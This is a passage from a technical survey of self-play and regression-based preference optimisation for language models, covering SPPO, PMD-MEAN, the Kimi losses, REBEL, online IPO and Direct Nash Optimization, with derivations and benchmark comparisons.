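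The implied probabilities add to about 1.29, and A's alone exceeds one. The sum is always exp(log Z − η/2), which is never below one. It is 1.003 at η = 1, where the constant causes almost no error, but about 10^30 at η = 1000.

A network always produces probabilities that add to one, so it cannot match all of the targets. The "best fit" column gives the policy with the smallest average squared error, weighting each response by its current probability. This policy moves in the same direction as the exact update, but not as far.

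Expanding the square explains why. Let δ = log Z_t − η/2. For any policy π whose probabilities add to one,

loss with the constant = loss with the exact log Z_t + 2δ KL(π_t ‖ π) − δ²

The last term does not depend on π. The middle term penalises moving away from π_t, and its weight δ grows with the size of the exact step. The penalty becomes very large if π almost stops producing a response that π_t produces often, so it mainly limits how far the probabilities of losing responses fall. In the table, B and C keep more of their probability than under the exact update.

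### The mean reward

SPPO's constant, η/2, can also be interpreted as η times the average win rate under π_t, which is exactly 1/2. A method that maximises some other reward could make the same approximation by replacing log Z_t with the current policy's mean reward, suitably scaled.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) analyse this approximation for general rewards between 0 and 1 in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*. They call the resulting method PMD-MEAN, where PMD stands for policy mirror descent. Its target log-ratio is Δ(y)/τ, where τ = 1/η is the weight on the KL penalty and Δ(y) is the reward of y minus the mean reward under π_t. They call the version that keeps log Z_t, or an estimate of it, PMD-PART.

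Setting the reward to w_t(y) turns PMD-MEAN's loss into SPPO's, so Xu and colleagues' description of the PMD-MEAN solution also applies to SPPO. It still assumes that the win rates are exact, the training responses are a fair sample from π_t, and the network can represent any policy. SPPO's experiments break the second assumption by training on only the best and worst of five responses. Unlike other methods, SPPO has no error from estimating the mean reward, because the mean win rate is always 1/2, even among five responses scored against one another.

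The exact minimiser of the PMD-MEAN loss is

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp( Δ(y)/τ − W( (λ/τ²) exp(Δ(y)/τ) ) )

Here W is the Lambert W function, which returns the number w for which w e^w equals its input, and λ ≥ 0 makes the probabilities add to one. The exact mirror descent step subtracts the same amount from every target, which is 0.25 in the example at η = 10. W increases with its input, so PMD-MEAN subtracts more from the targets of better responses. In the same example, it subtracts 0.29 from A's target, 0.15 from C's and 0.06 from B's, which produces the best fit in the table.

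Xu and colleagues then show that the same policy solves a different regularised problem. It maximises

Σ_y π(y) r(y) − τ KL(π ‖ π_t) − (λ/2τ) χ²(π ‖ π_t)

where χ²(π ‖ π_t) = Σ_y π_t(y) [π(y)/π_t(y) − 1]². The χ² divergence squares the relative change in each probability, so it charges far more than KL does for multiplying a response's probability by a large factor. Replacing log Z_t by the mean reward therefore amounts to taking a mirror descent step with an extra penalty that nobody wrote into the loss. A preference method called χPO adds the same kind of penalty deliberately, to stop a policy trained on fixed data from over-optimising.

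### When correct answers are rare

The extra penalty depends on the rewards. Suppose each response has reward 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not, and the current policy is correct with probability p. As τ shrinks, the KL penalty vanishes, but λ/τ approaches p(1 − p), so the χ² penalty remains.

The exact update and PMD-MEAN differ most clearly on incorrect responses. The exact update multiplies their probability by about e^(−1/τ)/p, while PMD-MEAN multiplies it by about e^(−p/τ). The p in the exponent comes from the χ² penalty. When a policy is almost always correct, shifting more probability to correct responses raises the reward at a rate of 1 and the χ² penalty at a rate of 1 − p, so the net incentive is p.

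If a model solves a problem 1% of the time and τ = 0.05, one exact update would raise its success rate to almost 100%, while the ideal PMD-MEAN update would raise it to about 38%. However, the exact update requires knowing log Z_t, which is 15.4 here.

Now suppose the model generates 16 responses, and we estimate log Z_t for each one from the other 15, as Xu and colleagues do. In 85% of such groups, every response is incorrect, so the estimates and targets are all 0. If exactly one response is correct, the estimate for each incorrect response is 17.3, so its target is −17.3. PMD-MEAN gives those responses a target of −1.3. A single correct response therefore means that PMD-PART's targets would reduce the probabilities of the other 15 almost to zero, while PMD-MEAN's would reduce them by about three quarters.

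Both methods give the lucky answer a target of 20, which is far too high. Xu and colleagues' simulations, also at τ = 0.05, show that such inflated targets for correct answers account for most of PMD-MEAN's error. With enough samples, the error disappears from the trained policy because probabilities must add to one, which returns the log-ratios to the Lambert W solution.

Their analysis puts the turning point at about 1/p responses per prompt, or 100 in this example. PMD-PART's targets are much less accurate than PMD-MEAN's below this number, but above it their error falls quickly, and PMD-PART can achieve the faster progress it makes in the ideal case. The advantage of the mean reward thus depends on having few samples. SPPO, whose mean reward never changes, has no direct counterpart to the adaptation to p. Instead, the spread of the win rates determines how strong its extra penalty is.

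### Mathematics experiments

Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen models on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. Each batch contained 512 problems with 16 responses per problem, and they updated the model 16 times before generating new responses. They tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), sampling 32 solutions per problem.

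The main baseline was GRPO, a widely used policy gradient method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The other baselines were GSPO, a more stable variant, and a plain policy gradient method that generated new responses for every update. The table gives average accuracy over the two exams, with the best setting of τ for PMD-MEAN.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
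|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8% | 32.2% |
| GSPO | 13.8% | 44.0% |
| Policy gradient, new responses for every update | 18.5% | not reported |
| PMD-MEAN | 19.6% | 44.0% |

PMD-MEAN's lead over GRPO is large for both models. Its lead over the plain policy gradient is not convincing, because its own score on the smaller model went from 19.6% to 17.6% and back to 19.6% as τ rose from 0.005 to 0.01 to 0.02. Its advantage over the policy gradient is speed, because generating responses in large batches made training about four and a half times as fast per token. On the larger model, GSPO did as well as PMD-MEAN.

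The most direct evidence on the normalising factor comes from comparing PMD-MEAN with PMD-PART, which differ only in how they treat log Z_t. PMD-MEAN trained stably on the 7B model, while PMD-PART was highly unstable and could collapse even with a much larger τ, which should have made its steps smaller. The recorded log-ratios also matched the theory. PMD-MEAN lowered probabilities less than PMD-PART did, and lowered them more as accuracy improved. These runs used right-or-wrong rewards, so they support the mechanism but do not measure how much it contributes to SPPO's results on preferences.

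### The Kimi models

The mean-reward approximation that Xu and colleagues studied comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that used it to train its Kimi models. *Kimi k1.5* (2025) starts from the same KL-regularised step, with the correctness of an answer as the reward and the current model as the reference. It first estimates τ log Z from samples, then reports that the mean of the sampled rewards works well in practice. Its justification is that τ log Z approaches the mean reward as τ goes to infinity. Steps are very small in that limit, and Xu and colleagues point out that the two quantities differ considerably at the smaller values of τ that make training reasonably fast.

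Moonshot kept the loss for its next model. *Kimi K2* (2025) writes it as the squared difference between a response's reward, centred on the group mean, and τ times its log-ratio. For tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing, the reward comes from the model comparing pairs of its own responses against written criteria. The method is then close to SPPO, which also fits log-ratios to centred scores derived from pairwise comparisons.

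*Kimi K2.5* (2026) keeps the group mean and a squared penalty on log-ratios, but it computes the loss token by token and drops the gradient from any token whose log-ratio is outside a set interval. Moonshot found this clipping essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls, where small differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them add up. The implicit χ² penalty was evidently not enough to keep training stable on these tasks, and Xu and colleagues' theorem does not cover the modified loss.

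## Fitting each response's log-ratio: Self-Play Preference Optimization

SPPO approximates the mirror descent step by estimating win rates from a few samples and replacing log Z_t with η/2. Wu and colleagues tested it in 2024 on models with seven to nine billion parameters. They needed only these models, a small preference model and about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, and they discarded the dataset's stored responses.

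### One round of training

The prompts last for three rounds, at about 20,000 per round. Each round has five steps.

1. The current policy π_t generates five responses to each prompt.
2. PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compares every pair of responses. It takes the prompt and both responses as input and returns a score s(y, y'), which gives P(y ≻ y') = σ(s(y, y')).
3. Each response's estimated win rate, ŵ(y), is the average of its five preference probabilities, counting 1/2 for the tie with itself.
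4. The response with the highest average score becomes the winner, and the one with the lowest becomes the loser. The other three drop out.
5. Training minimises the squared error below for the winner and the loser, and the resulting model starts the next round.

( log [π_θ(y|x) / π_t(y|x)] − η (ŵ(y) − 1/2) )²

PairRM scores pairs and gives no response a reward of its own, so it can represent circular preferences.

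Win rates estimated from five samples are coarse. If PairRM ranks the responses in a strict order and gives the higher-ranked response in every pair a win probability of 1, the estimated win rates are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. No response can get more than 0.9, even one that would beat everything else the policy might write.

Step 4 also changes which responses the policy learns from. If responses are strictly ordered, the best response π_t can produce always wins its group, while a median response is the winner or the loser only one time in eight. The selection uses average scores, which are log-odds, whereas the targets use average probabilities, so the two averages can rank responses differently when one comparison is very lopsided.

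The first two steps take most of the time. In *S-SPPO*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that a round on Llama-3-8B took about 66 minutes with eight H100 GPUs, including about 49 minutes to generate and score the responses.

### The loss for a winner and a loser

To compare SPPO with other losses, Wu and colleagues treat the labels as certain, with a win rate of 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser. Let a be the winner's log-ratio divided by η, and b the loser's. Divided by η², the loss for the pair is

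(a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)²

In the same notation, the IPO loss is (a − b − 1)², which is zero whenever the gap between a and b is 1. A little algebra separates SPPO's loss into that term and another:

(a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)² = ½(a − b − 1)² + ½(a + b)²

The second term pulls a and b towards equal and opposite values, so the winner's probability rises and the loser's falls. Wu and colleagues see this as SPPO's advantage over pairwise losses, which fit only the gap between a and b.

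TRL, a widely used training library, includes this version of the loss. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation lists it as "sppo_hard", which always assigns 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser. A developer can run it on a fixed preference dataset, without repeated rounds, sampling or win rates. Training this way uses SPPO's loss but does not take a mirror descent step against the model's own responses.

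### What a step size of 1000 does

Wu and colleagues set η = 1000. A response with an estimated win rate of 0.8 then has a target log-ratio of 1000 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 300. Reaching that target would multiply the response's probability by e^300, or about 10^130.

Many winners' log-ratios cannot rise that far, because a probability cannot exceed one. A 400-token response whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of 0.8 under π_t has a log-probability of 400 × log 0.8, or about −89, so its log-ratio cannot exceed about 89. Losers' log-ratios can fall without limit, but one pass over 20,000 prompts in batches of 64 gives about 310 updates, which at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ are unlikely to bring those log-ratios anywhere near −300.

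It is better that training misses these targets, because hitting them would make the policy jump between best replies, which a mirror descent step is supposed to prevent. In the running example, the targets would be 70 for A, −110 for B and −10 for C. With exact updates at η = 1000, the policy would produce A almost every time after one round and C almost every time after two. The convergence bound is also uninformative at this η, because its first term, η/4, is 250 and a duality gap is never more than 1.

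With targets this far away, the loss acts as a weighted push. Write ℓ for a response's log-ratio and m for ŵ(y) − 1/2, and expand the square:

(ℓ − ηm)² = η²m² − 2η [ mℓ − ℓ²/(2η) ]

The first term on the right is a constant, so minimising the loss means maximising the bracket. The part mℓ pushes the response's log-probability up or down in proportion to m. The part ℓ²/(2η) holds the policy back very little. For a response with m = 0.3 whose log-ratio has reached 10, the two parts are 3 and 0.05, and the weight on its gradient has fallen only from 300 to 290.

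How far the policy moves in a round therefore depends much more on the learning rate and the number of updates than on η. This is especially true with RMSProp, the optimiser the team used for its Gemma model. It divides each gradient by a running average of the gradient's recent size, so multiplying η by ten would barely change the updates.

The term (a + b)² is also weak at this scale. Suppose training has lowered both log-ratios by 10 nats, the problem the term should correct. Then a and b are both −0.01, and the weights for raising the winner and lowering the loser are 1.02 and 0.98, where IPO would keep them equal. So this term probably does little to explain SPPO's results at η = 1000. It matters much more when the targets are small enough for training to reach. At β = 0.1, a common setting for DPO, the hard-label version has targets of only 5 and −5 nats.

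### SPPO as a policy gradient method

Because the squared loss has the gradient of a policy gradient method with a baseline, Wu and colleagues call SPPO a "semi-online" version of such a method. With reward r, log-ratio ℓ and baseline v, the gradient of the KL-regularised objective is the average, over responses from the policy being trained, of

(r − ℓ/η − v) ∇ log π_θ(y|x)

and this equals −η/2 times the gradient of (r − ℓ/η − v)². Setting r to the win rate and v to 1/2 gives SPPO's loss, up to a constant factor.

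The match would be exact at the first update of a round if training used all five responses and had exact win rates. After that update, the samples come from an older policy. Keeping only the best and worst responses also gives extra weight to the extremes. At η = 1000 the KL part, ℓ/η, is close to zero, which leaves a plain policy gradient on the win rate, with samples up to one round old. Common policy gradient methods such as PPO clip their updates to cope with old samples, but SPPO does not and relies on short rounds instead.

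A second argument for the squared loss concerns individual tokens. At the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective, a token's log-ratio divided by η is the change it makes to the soft value, which is roughly the win rate to expect from the text so far. These changes add up to the finished response's win rate minus the prompt's soft value, and the loss fits this total. A token that commits an answer to a mistake would have a negative log-ratio, even in an otherwise good response. But training at η = 1000 stops well short of the optimum, and until then every token in a response gets the same push.

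### Results from 2024

The main experiments started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. For comparison, Wu and colleagues ran iterated DPO and iterated IPO in the same pipeline, changing only the loss. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, with the average response length in characters after the third round.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
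| SPPO | 24.79% | 26.89% | 28.53% | 2,163 |
| Iterated DPO | 23.81% | 24.23% | 22.30% | 2,189 |
| Iterated IPO | 23.78% | 21.08% | 20.06% | 2,760 |

The untrained model scored 17.11%. After one round, all three methods had gained about seven points and were within about one point of each other. SPPO gained its lead over the next two rounds. It kept improving, while DPO finished below its first-round score and IPO fell in both rounds.

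The size of SPPO's lead depends on which DPO run is the baseline. Snorkel AI had already released a model trained from the same Mistral checkpoint with three rounds of iterated DPO, also on PairRM's labels. Its length-controlled win rate was 26.39%, higher than any round of Wu and colleagues' own DPO, which cuts SPPO's lead from 6.2 points to 2.1. Without length control, SPPO scored 31.02% and Snorkel's model 30.22%. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 30% can be as high as 1.6 points, so that difference is too small to be meaningful. Length control separates the two models because Snorkel's responses were longer, at 2,736 characters. DPO with a different training recipe could therefore come close to SPPO's score, though it produced longer answers.

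SPPO also improved stronger models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 22.92% to 31.73%, 35.15% and 38.77% over three rounds. Gemma-2-9B, which Wu and colleagues added in June 2024, rose from 45.08% to 53.27%.

Results on other benchmarks were less consistent. MT-Bench consists of 80 multi-turn questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. Mistral scored 7.51 before training and 7.21, 7.49 and 7.59 after the three rounds of SPPO. Iterated DPO scored at most 7.09, but Snorkel's DPO model scored 7.58. SPPO's clearest win over a strong DPO baseline was on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests, where it raised Mistral from 12.6% to 23.3%, compared with 20.7% for Snorkel's model.

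The Open LLM Leaderboard covers six tests of knowledge and reasoning, which preference training does not directly target. SPPO raised Mistral's average at first, but scores for SPPO, DPO and IPO all declined after the first or second round. Wu and colleagues suggest an "alignment tax", meaning that training towards PairRM's preferences may weaken some general abilities.

The paper also used PairRM to judge the trained models directly against each other, and IPO beat SPPO in the last round. This result is hard to reconcile with the game-theoretic account. PairRM defines the game that all these methods train on, so if SPPO did better because it came closer to the equilibrium, it should also win when PairRM is the judge. IPO seems to have optimised further for PairRM's preferences and lost quality as judged by GPT-4, while its responses grew from 1,693 to 2,760 characters. SPPO's advantage on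 AlpacaEval then looks more like resistance to over-optimising for a small, imperfect judge than closeness to the equilibrium.

An ablation tested how much the win-rate estimates matter. Wu and colleagues still generated five responses and chose the best and worst, but they estimated the win rates from only those two (K = 2). The winner's estimate is then

ŵ(y_w) = ½ [ 1/2 + P(y_w ≻ y_l) ]

which cannot exceed 0.75. Using all five responses was better after the first round, but the difference shrank in later rounds, and the K = 2 models showed less tendency to write longer answers. This fits the idea of a weighted push. Using two responses mostly shrinks all the targets together, which matters little when training never reaches them.

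### When the judge separates equivalent answers

If a judge returns an extreme probability for two nearly identical responses, SPPO makes a large update without a real quality difference to justify it. Chen and colleagues checked for this by comparing each pair's margin, |ŵ − 1/2|, with the similarity S of the two responses. They computed S as the cosine similarity between the responses' embeddings from a small text encoder, with negative values set to zero. PairRM often produced large margins even when S was above 0.9, and two other encoders gave similar results.

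Their method, S-SPPO, shrinks the targets for similar pairs:

ŵ_c(y) = 1/2 + (1 − S)(ŵ(y) − 1/2)

At η = 1000, a winner with an estimated win rate of 0.9 has a target of 400 nats. If its similarity to the loser is 0.95, the target drops to 20. Training never reaches either target, so in practice the reduction gives near-duplicate pairs much less weight than other pairs. A second term in the loss pushes the network's internal representations of the winner and the loser apart.

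Chen and colleagues prove that if each preference probability is shrunk in this way, the probabilities for the two orders of a pair still add to one. The game therefore stays constant-sum, and the 1/√T guarantee still holds, but for the equilibrium of the altered game, which may differ from that of the original preferences. The proof shrinks every comparison by its own similarity, while the simpler implementation averages the original probabilities first and then shrinks the result by the similarity of the chosen pair.

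The table compares the two methods on Llama-3-8B. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled and come from a newer judge setup, under which the original SPPO model scores 44.79% instead of 38.77%.

| Benchmark | Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | SPPO | 35.69% | 42.24% | 44.79% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | S-SPPO | 38.18% | 44.77% | 47.46% |
| MT-Bench | SPPO | 8.01 | 7.97 | 7.93 |
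| MT-Bench | S-SPPO | 8.03 | 8.21 | 8.22 |
| Arena-Hard | SPPO | 31.0% | 30.1% | 29.8% |
| Arena-Hard | S-SPPO | 30.0% | 30.6% | 31.5% |

SPPO's score on Arena-Hard falls by 1.2 points, which Chen and colleagues call a "severe performance collapse". The benchmark has 500 prompts and a standard error of about two points. The decline on MT-Bench is just as slight. S-SPPO scores higher than SPPO in the last round on all three benchmarks, which is better evidence than any one of the trends.

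In the ablation, shrinking the targets alone gave 46.16% on AlpacaEval, and adding the second term alone gave 45.20%. The row with neither change exactly matches the scores of Wu and colleagues' released models, so it appears to come from those models rather than a new run. Some of the 2.7-point gain may therefore come from other differences in training.

Answers with similar embeddings are not always equivalent. Two solutions to a mathematics problem can differ by one minus sign, and the judge may then be right to score them differently. Shrinking the target weakens the update but never reverses its direction, so the main harm is probably slower learning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B scored 76.4% before training, 78.2% with SPPO and 78.9% with S-SPPO. Chen and colleagues still limit their claims to general language tasks, because most encoders are poor at detecting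 such small changes.

verl's *Recipe* (2025), a community implementation for the open-source training library verl, applies SPPO directly to mathematics. It raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the MATH benchmark from 46.6 to 65.6 in 20 epochs. Both scores come from verl's own evaluation, which may differ from the official one for that model. The result is evidence that SPPO can train a model on such problems, but the recipe reports no run with another loss, so DPO or an ordinary policy gradient might have produced as large a gain.

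## Fitting differences between two responses: REBEL, online IPO and Direct Nash Optimization

Fitting the difference between two responses, instead of each response's own target as SPPO does, cancels log Z_t and leaves

d(y, y') = η [w_t(y) − w_t(y')]

where d(y, y') is the log-ratio of y minus the log-ratio of y', both measured against π_t. In the running example with η = 1, the targets are 0.18 for A over B, 0.10 for C over B and 0.08 for A over C. The last two add up to the first, as differences between win rates always do, so one policy can meet all three targets. That policy is the exact mirror descent update.

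Three methods from 2024 fit differences of this kind. They use different targets and penalise errors in different ways.

### REBEL: regression on reward differences

Gao and colleagues fit the difference by least squares. REBEL's loss for a pair is

( d(y, y')/η − [r(x,y) − r(x,y')] )²

where r is usually the score from a reward model. In each round, the current policy generates y, and y' comes from a base distribution μ, which can be a stored dataset or the current policy itself. A DPO loss would record only which response scored higher, whereas REBEL also uses the size of the gap.

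Suppose the loss is zero for every possible pair. Then the log-ratio of y divided by η, minus r(x,y), must be the same number c(x) for every response. Rearranging gives

π_{t+1}(y|x) = π_t(y|x) exp(η r(x,y)) exp(η c(x))

The probabilities add to one, so exp(η c(x)) must equal 1/Z. An exact fit is therefore a mirror descent step, and it doesn't require computing Z because the network's output probabilities are already normalised.

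No network will fit every possible response, so Gao and colleagues also prove a bound that requires only a small average error on the kind of pairs used in training. If the mean squared error is at most ε in each of T rounds, at least one of the T policies has a mean reward within about √(1/T) + √(Cε) of any comparison policy π*. Here C is the largest value of π*(y|x)/μ(y|x), the same kind of coverage ratio that limits offline DPO.

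### The link to natural policy gradient

REBEL also has a close connection to an older reinforcement learning method. Let g(y) be the gradient of log π_θ(y|x) at the start of the round. For a small change δ in the parameters, the log-ratio of y is approximately g(y)·δ. Substituting this into the loss gives an ordinary linear regression:

E ( [g(y) − g(y')]·δ/η − [r(x,y) − r(x,y')] )²

Solving this linear approximation exactly is one step of the Gauss-Newton method for least squares. If both responses come from π_t, the average of g is zero, so the cross terms vanish and the solution is

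δ = η F⁻¹ E[ g(y) (r(x,y) − r̄) ], with F = E[ g(y) g(y)ᵀ ]

where r̄ is the mean reward under π_t. This is the natural policy gradient, which Sham Kakade introduced in 2001. The matrix F, called the Fisher information matrix, describes how strongly each change in the parameters affects the policy's outputs. Dividing by it keeps the step small in KL divergence, even if some parameters move a long way. For a model with eight billion parameters, F would have 6.4 × 10^19 entries. REBEL avoids computing it by running a standard optimiser on the original loss.

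The first gradient step of a round is simpler. The policy still equals π_t, so d is zero and the step is proportional to

[r(x,y) − r(x,y')] [g(y) − g(y')]

With two responses per prompt, RLOO, a policy gradient method that uses the other samples' mean reward as a baseline, makes the same update. The methods differ only once the policy has moved away from π_t and the log-ratios start to reduce the remaining error.

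### REBEL's results

The main test was summarising Reddit posts with Pythia models of three sizes. GPT-4 compared 600 summaries from each model with summaries written by people. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary.

| Method | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 24.9 | 28.2 | 45.2 |
| DPO on stored pairs | 42.7 | 53.7 | 68.4 |
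| Iterated DPO | 47.2 | 63.1 | not reported |
| PPO | 51.7 | 67.4 | 77.6 |
| REBEL | 55.1 | 70.2 | 78.1 |

Iterated DPO is the most informative baseline. It used the same reward model and also generated two responses per prompt, but used the rewards only to label one response the winner and the other the loser. REBEL scored 7.9 points higher on the smallest model and 7.1 points higher on the next smallest, while the standard deviation across three training runs was about 1.4 points. The size of the reward gap therefore appears to carry useful information that iterated DPO discards. At 6.9B parameters, REBEL and PPO perform about equally well, though the PPO score comes from another paper. REBEL requires less computation than PPO, which must also train a second network to predict rewards.

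Gao and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the best and worst of five responses per prompt, as scored by the reward model ArmoRM. DPO used the same pairs as REBEL's first round.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.9% | 22.6% | 22.3% |
| DPO, one round | 44.9% | 41.6% | 34.0% |
| REBEL, round 1 | 48.3% | 41.8% | 34.5% |
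| REBEL, round 2 | 50.0% | 48.5% | 30.4% |
| REBEL, round 3 | 49.7% | 48.1% | 30.0% |

After one round, REBEL and DPO had almost the same raw win rate, and REBEL led by 3.4 points only after length control. Two more rounds of REBEL improved its AlpacaEval results slightly but reduced its gain on Arena-Hard from 12.2 points to 7.7. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the training data. They ran DPO for only one round, so their results can't be used to compare the two losses over several rounds.

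All these runs used a reward model. For preferences that no reward can express, Gao and colleagues replace each reward with a comparison against a third response y'' from the current policy. On the 0-to-1 scale, the target becomes P(y ≻ y'') − P(y' ≻ y''). For A and B in the running example, the target is 0.3 if y'' is A or B, but −0.3 if it is C. Averaged over the current policy, the target is 0.18, the difference in win rates. A squared loss fits the average of noisy targets, so one sampled y'' per pair is enough in principle. Gao and colleagues prove a convergence result for this version but leave experiments with preference models to future work.

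*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) extends REBEL to users whose preferences differ from those in the training data. Its method, DRO-REBEL, first posted in September 2025, minimises REBEL's worst-case error over all data distributions within a set distance of the training data. Sahu and Wells prove that with n comparisons and d parameters, the squared error in the parameters shrinks in proportion to d/n, up to logarithmic factors. The proof assumes linear rewards and log-linear policies, which are much simpler than a language model. In tests that changed the mix of preferences after training, DRO-REBEL did better than both standard and earlier robust methods.

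### Why IPO can use a fixed margin

REBEL needs a numerical score for every response. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) needs only a winner and a loser. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, choose a fixed opponent μ and maximise

P(π ≻ μ) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The solution multiplies π_ref(y) by exp(P(y ≻ μ)/τ) and normalises. If μ and π_ref are both the current policy, this is the mirror descent step with η = 1/τ. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) explains the IPO loss through the same subtraction of log-ratios. The loss itself contains no win rates:

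( d(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2τ) )²

Here d uses log-ratios against π_ref. The loss sets the same target margin for every labelled pair, although the true differences vary. Averaging over the labels recovers this variation. If y beats y' with probability P, the target margin is 1/(2τ) in a fraction P of the labels and −1/(2τ) in the rest, so its average is (P − 1/2)/τ.

These average targets can still conflict. With τ = 1, the running example gives the following values.

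| Pair | Chance that the first wins | Average target | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| B over C | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.10 |
| C over A | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.08 |
| Sum around the circle | | 0.6 | 0 |

Differences between log-ratios must add to zero around any cycle of responses, so no policy can match all the average targets when preferences are circular. Least squares finds the closest policy, weighting each pair by how often it occurs. When both responses are independent samples from μ, the best fit for each pair is exactly the difference between the two responses' win rates against μ, divided by τ, and the circular part of the preferences averages out.

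This argument depends on how the pairs are sampled. When Wu and colleagues compared IPO with SPPO, they paired the best and worst of five responses. This changes both the weights and the labels, so the fitted differences are no longer differences in win rates.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that a uniform margin strengthens the training signal for pairs of nearly equal quality and weakens it for clear-cut pairs. This is a fair description when each pair has only one label, because the network can memorise that label and there are no others to average it with. However, the finite margin stops the log-ratios from growing without limit, as they can under DPO when all labels agree.

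### Online IPO and the regularised game

In the original method, μ is whatever policy produced the dataset. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with the policy being trained. Each update uses two new responses from that policy, while π_ref stays fixed. The loss is otherwise unchanged, and its gradient ignores how the parameters affect which responses are sampled.

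Because the opponent now changes with the policy, training can settle only at a policy that satisfies

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ) / Z

The policy appears on both sides of the equation, so it is the best response to itself. It is therefore the Nash equilibrium of a regularised preference game, in which each player's payoff is its probability of winning, minus τ times its own KL divergence from π_ref, plus τ times its opponent's. The supervised loss thus leads to an equilibrium when the model generates its own data, even though the loss was derived without reference to a game.

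The connection also holds before training converges. Calandriello and colleagues prove that the expected gradient of online IPO is proportional to the self-play gradient in this game. They also show that online DPO generally has a different solution.

The regularised equilibrium can be far from the equilibrium without a KL penalty, which is (1/3, 1/6, 1/2) in the running example. With the current policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) as π_ref, the regularised equilibrium is about (0.53, 0.27, 0.20) at τ = 1 and (0.57, 0.11, 0.32) at τ = 0.1. It approaches the equilibrium without the penalty only as τ approaches zero.

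Calandriello and colleagues tested online IPO on summarising news articles, with a policy of 770 million parameters and a preference model of three billion. They removed some noise by weighting the loss for each possible winner by the preference model's probability instead of sampling a label. They then used Google's PaLM 2 to compare the trained models' summaries. Online IPO won 60.8% of comparisons with online DPO, 62.1% with Nash-MD-PG (a policy gradient method for a similar game) and 79.1% with reinforcement learning on a reward model. The standard deviations across pairs of training runs were between one and four percentage points. IPO-MD, a variant that samples from a mixture of the current and reference policies, did about as well as online IPO.

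The results do not establish Calandriello and colleagues' conclusion that online IPO and IPO-MD are closer to a Nash optimum than the other methods, because a policy can beat five particular opponents and still lose badly to a sixth, and PaLM 2 was not the preference model that defined the game. The experiment does show that online IPO can beat online DPO when both have tuned KL weights. In Wu and colleagues' runs, iterated IPO finished below iterated DPO, but those runs used selected pairs and only three large batches of responses, so they did not test the method that Calandriello and colleagues analyse.

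### Direct Nash Optimization in theory

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, return to mirror descent in rounds, with π_t as the reference and the win rate as the score. Their method, DNO, turns the difference between two win rates into a target between 0 and 1, and turns the log-ratio difference into a prediction:

z = σ(w_t(y) − w_t(y')), ẑ = σ(d(y, y')/η)

The loss is the cross-entropy between z and ẑ, −z log ẑ − (1 − z) log(1 − ẑ). It is smallest when ẑ = z, which requires d(y, y') = η[w_t(y) − w_t(y')]. An exact fit again gives the mirror descent step. The η in Direct Nash Optimization is the inverse of the step size η used here.

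In theory, DNO is very close to REBEL with win rates as rewards. Near its minimum, DNO's cross-entropy loss is approximately a squared error times a weight that falls only from 0.125 to 0.098 as the win-rate gap rises from 0 to its maximum of 1. The choice between the two losses should therefore matter little once the fit is good.

For A and B in the running example, z is σ(0.18), or 0.545. This is much lower than the 0.8 probability that A beats B, because z depends on how each response fares against the whole current policy.

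Rosset and colleagues also put a lower limit on the progress made in each round. The current policy scores 1/2 on the mirror descent objective, since it ties with itself and pays no penalty. The exact update maximises that objective, so

P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ 1/2 + KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t)/η

They call this monotonic improvement. It guarantees only that each policy beats the one before it. When preferences are circular, a series of policies can meet this guarantee and still return to its starting point. For example, B can beat A, C can beat B, and A can beat C.

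### From DNO to iterated DPO

The exact win rates are too expensive to compute, so the practical version of DNO does not use them as targets. It picks pairs with a clear winner and sets z to 1. The loss becomes

−log σ(β d(y_w, y_l))

which is the DPO loss with π_t as the reference policy. Rosset and colleagues acknowledge that the practical algorithm is an iterative version of DPO.

This replacement leaves a large gap between theory and practice. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so two of them can differ by at most 1, and z is at most σ(1), about 0.73. No pair in the theory therefore has a target close to 1, even when the winner is much better than the loser.

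Rosset and colleagues address this by rescaling. Multiplying the win rates and the KL coefficient by the same constant c does not change the mirror descent update, but it raises the target to σ(c × gap). The coefficient in the loss becomes β = c/η, where η is the step size. A target of 0.99 requires c × gap to be about 4.6, so with a gap of 0.5 and a step size of 1, c and β are both about 9.2. A large c also weakens their error bound, which is why they keep only pairs with a large margin.

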